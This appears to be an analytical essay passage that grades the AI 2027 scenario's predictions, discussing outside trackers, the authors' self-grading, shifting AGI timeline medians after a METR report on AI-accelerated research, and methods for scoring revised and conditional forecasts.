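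Graders can disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would release a substantially bigger model in 2024. The outside grader listed this among his best predictions, but Collier told him that some bigger models had appeared. The essay gives no threshold for "substantially", so either judgment is reasonable.

The fullest review for 2025 and 2026 is Kokotajlo's conversation with Collier, in which he largely assessed his own predictions. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and thinks the real number is in the billions. He had also expected people to play video games with their AI assistants. He now says he should have estimated the cost, since processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

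### The record of AI 2027 so far

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that real progress was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025 and described every prediction for August as "essentially realized". That was too generous, because the best SWE-bench Verified score was only 81 percent at the end of the year, still below the scenario's prediction for August. The August predictions were also the easiest to get right, since they covered only the first four months after publication.

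A man or woman who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection to the authors runs a more systematic check. According to *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), AI agents gather evidence on 53 predictions every week, and the tracker's owner approves each change of status. In April 2026 the results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
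| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker owner's headline figure, 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent, are confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61 percent without the untestable predictions, and to 87 percent without the "emerging" ones as well. The owner also writes that most capability predictions are running behind, although only four of the 53 predictions have that status. The individual entries are therefore a better guide to how AI 2027 is doing than the owner's summaries. The tracker also uses the AI 2027 authors' own grading as a reference point, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

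The tracker's owner thinks risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which in April 2026 proved able to find thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. The owner matches Mythos to an AI that the scenario places in early 2027, and counts the prediction as coming true about a year early. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches it to a passage about late 2025, in which learning to code also makes an AI a good hacker, and by that reading the prediction came true a few months late. A rule written in advance would have settled which passage to use.

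FutureSearch is not an outside grader either, because it helped write the timelines forecast. It found "an unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events, though some are closer than others. In the story, the Department of Defense expands its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. FutureSearch also compares the government's later blacklisting of Anthropic to a passage in which the fictional company sidelines employees who sympathize with AI safety. These are different events with a similar political theme, and a grader who accepts such loose matches will find many.

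The authors published their own grading in February 2026. For each number in the story, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. If something takes four months in the story and six in reality, the pace is 67 percent. Their overall figure was about 65 percent. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and would have dominated a plain average. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent.

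The choice of baseline matters even more for time horizons. Actual progress was 104 percent as fast as in a typical run of the timeline model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66 percent as fast as in the faulty graph the team had published. The 66 percent figure is the fairer grade for the forecast that readers saw in April 2025, though the 104 percent figure is more useful for judging whether the model works.

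AI's contribution to software research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. In a comment, the AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh because AI's contribution had grown during the year, but a wrong starting level is still an error in the forecast.

The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They conceded one clear miss, the leading American company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the story but at most two months in reality. They also admitted that their description of how companies train AI to follow rules was already true when they published it.

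The pace of events so far can be used to revise a scenario's dates. The scenario's rapid takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

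The main predictions for 2026 fall due at the end of December, and the one about revenue looks closer to coming true than the one about time horizons. AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion, so at least one of them was near or above $55 billion. The typical model run has a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. METR measured about three hours for the Mythos preview in May, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months to reach that length.

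### How the authors changed their dates

The median forecasts behind the scenario moved later for most of a year after publication. The table shows the AGI medians that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
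| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. According to FutureSearch, both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an Automated Coder has to be. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier, and the team said it was somewhat more confident because its methods and evidence had improved.

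A much bigger change came less than three months later, on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

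Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone after the superhuman coder in AI 2027, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

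The update is based on several calculations of when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from people's reports of AI's effect on their productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring those runs to match a smaller speedup in May gives a later date.

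These results are less certain than they look. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If AI's 80 percent share applies on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the estimate of 1.7 (2^0.8), that range implies an AI speedup between about 1.2 and 2.4. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot narrow the range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

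Keeping only the runs that match the new observation also assumes that the model is sound. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure of the model, which gave the observation a 4 percent chance, and put the other 10 percent on a rival model that gave it a 40 percent chance. After the observation, the weights are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so confidence in the original model falls to 47 percent. The authors looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the analysis might contain errors.

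### When revision shows learning

Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but if they move a date whenever it becomes awkward, they can never be proved wrong. One way to tell whether they are learning or avoiding a miss is to check whether their revisions were predictable. Forecasters who already know they will soon move a date earlier should move it now, so over many revisions, a good forecaster's dates should move both earlier and later.

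By this test, Lifland learned too slowly before AI 2027. His median for AGI moved earlier with every revision, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. He says he had been correcting for a tendency of people in AI safety to expect AI too soon, and apparently he overcorrected. Since publication, he and Kokotajlo have each moved their forecasts both earlier and later, which is a good sign. But frequent large swings can mean that a forecaster overreacts to each new result. Mowshowitz worried that some people were reading too much into the November revisions.

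It also helps if forecasters say in advance which evidence they will watch. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project said that in 2026 it would watch company revenue, time horizons and other benchmarks, and studies of how much AI speeds up research. The METR report was the kind of evidence the team had said would matter, but the team had not said how large a speedup would change its dates, or by how much. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters could set similar triggers for revising their forecasts.

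Most importantly, forecasters should keep the old forecast on record when they make a new one. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster puts the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 30 percent, then lowers it to 10 percent in January 2026 and raises it to 60 percent in November 2026. Each number can be scored for as long as it stood, which is 9 months for the first, 10 for the second and 14 for the third.

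| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest forecast (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| All three, weighted by time | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| A forecaster who stayed at 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the superhuman coder arrives on time, the latest forecast will look excellent, but the revisions over the whole period will have done only slightly better than leaving the forecast unchanged. If it doesn't arrive, not revising would have been better. The AI Futures Project has made this scoring possible by publishing its past medians with dates and sources. A fair score would also include the later dates that the team held between AI 2027 and the November update, whose headline phrase "after all" might suggest that AI 2027 had been right all along.

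### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops, a problem known as reflexivity that Sarma and colleagues discuss among the limitations of current methods. A scenario about a race could persuade a company to race harder, which would make the forecast come true. A scenario about a catastrophe could persuade a government to prevent it, which would make the forecast look wrong. In a footnote, *AI 2027* denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kokotajlo and his coauthors hope the story does not come true and have worked to prevent it. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and the November update calls for an industry-wide pause.

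In principle, a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own influence. Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance if nobody gives a warning, and every 10 points of published probability lead to enough action to reduce the chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 60 percent brings the true chance down to 30. The only number that remains correct after publication is the one that solves

q = 0.6 − 0.5q

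which is 40 percent. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react, and someone who hears "40 percent" can't tell how much of the danger has already been discounted.

Conditional forecasts are clearer because they give a separate probability for each policy. A forecaster could publish a 60 percent chance of disaster if development continues and a 10 percent chance if governments slow it down. Readers can then see how much a slowdown might reduce the risk, and a slowdown wouldn't make the 60 percent estimate wrong. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind because a single probability doesn't help officials judge whether their decisions would change it.

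The AI Futures Project already makes conditional forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no slowdown, catastrophe or major supply disruption, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the condition fails, a grader should leave the forecast unscored instead of marking it wrong. But unless the forecasters define the condition precisely, they could use it to excuse a wrong forecast. If one company pauses for three months and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, they could argue either that the forecast failed or that it never applied. They should say now how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, to count as a slowdown.

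Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose half of all possible futures are mild. Governments do nothing in these, and 5 percent of them end in disaster. The other half are dangerous. Governments slow AI down in these, and 30 percent end in disaster, compared with 50 percent if governments had done nothing. An accurate forecaster would report a 30 percent chance of disaster with a slowdown and 5 percent without one. Slowing down then looks harmful, although it prevents two-fifths of the disasters in the dangerous futures. A forecaster can avoid this by comparing action and inaction in the same situation, for example after an AI company reports that its systems have automated most of its research.
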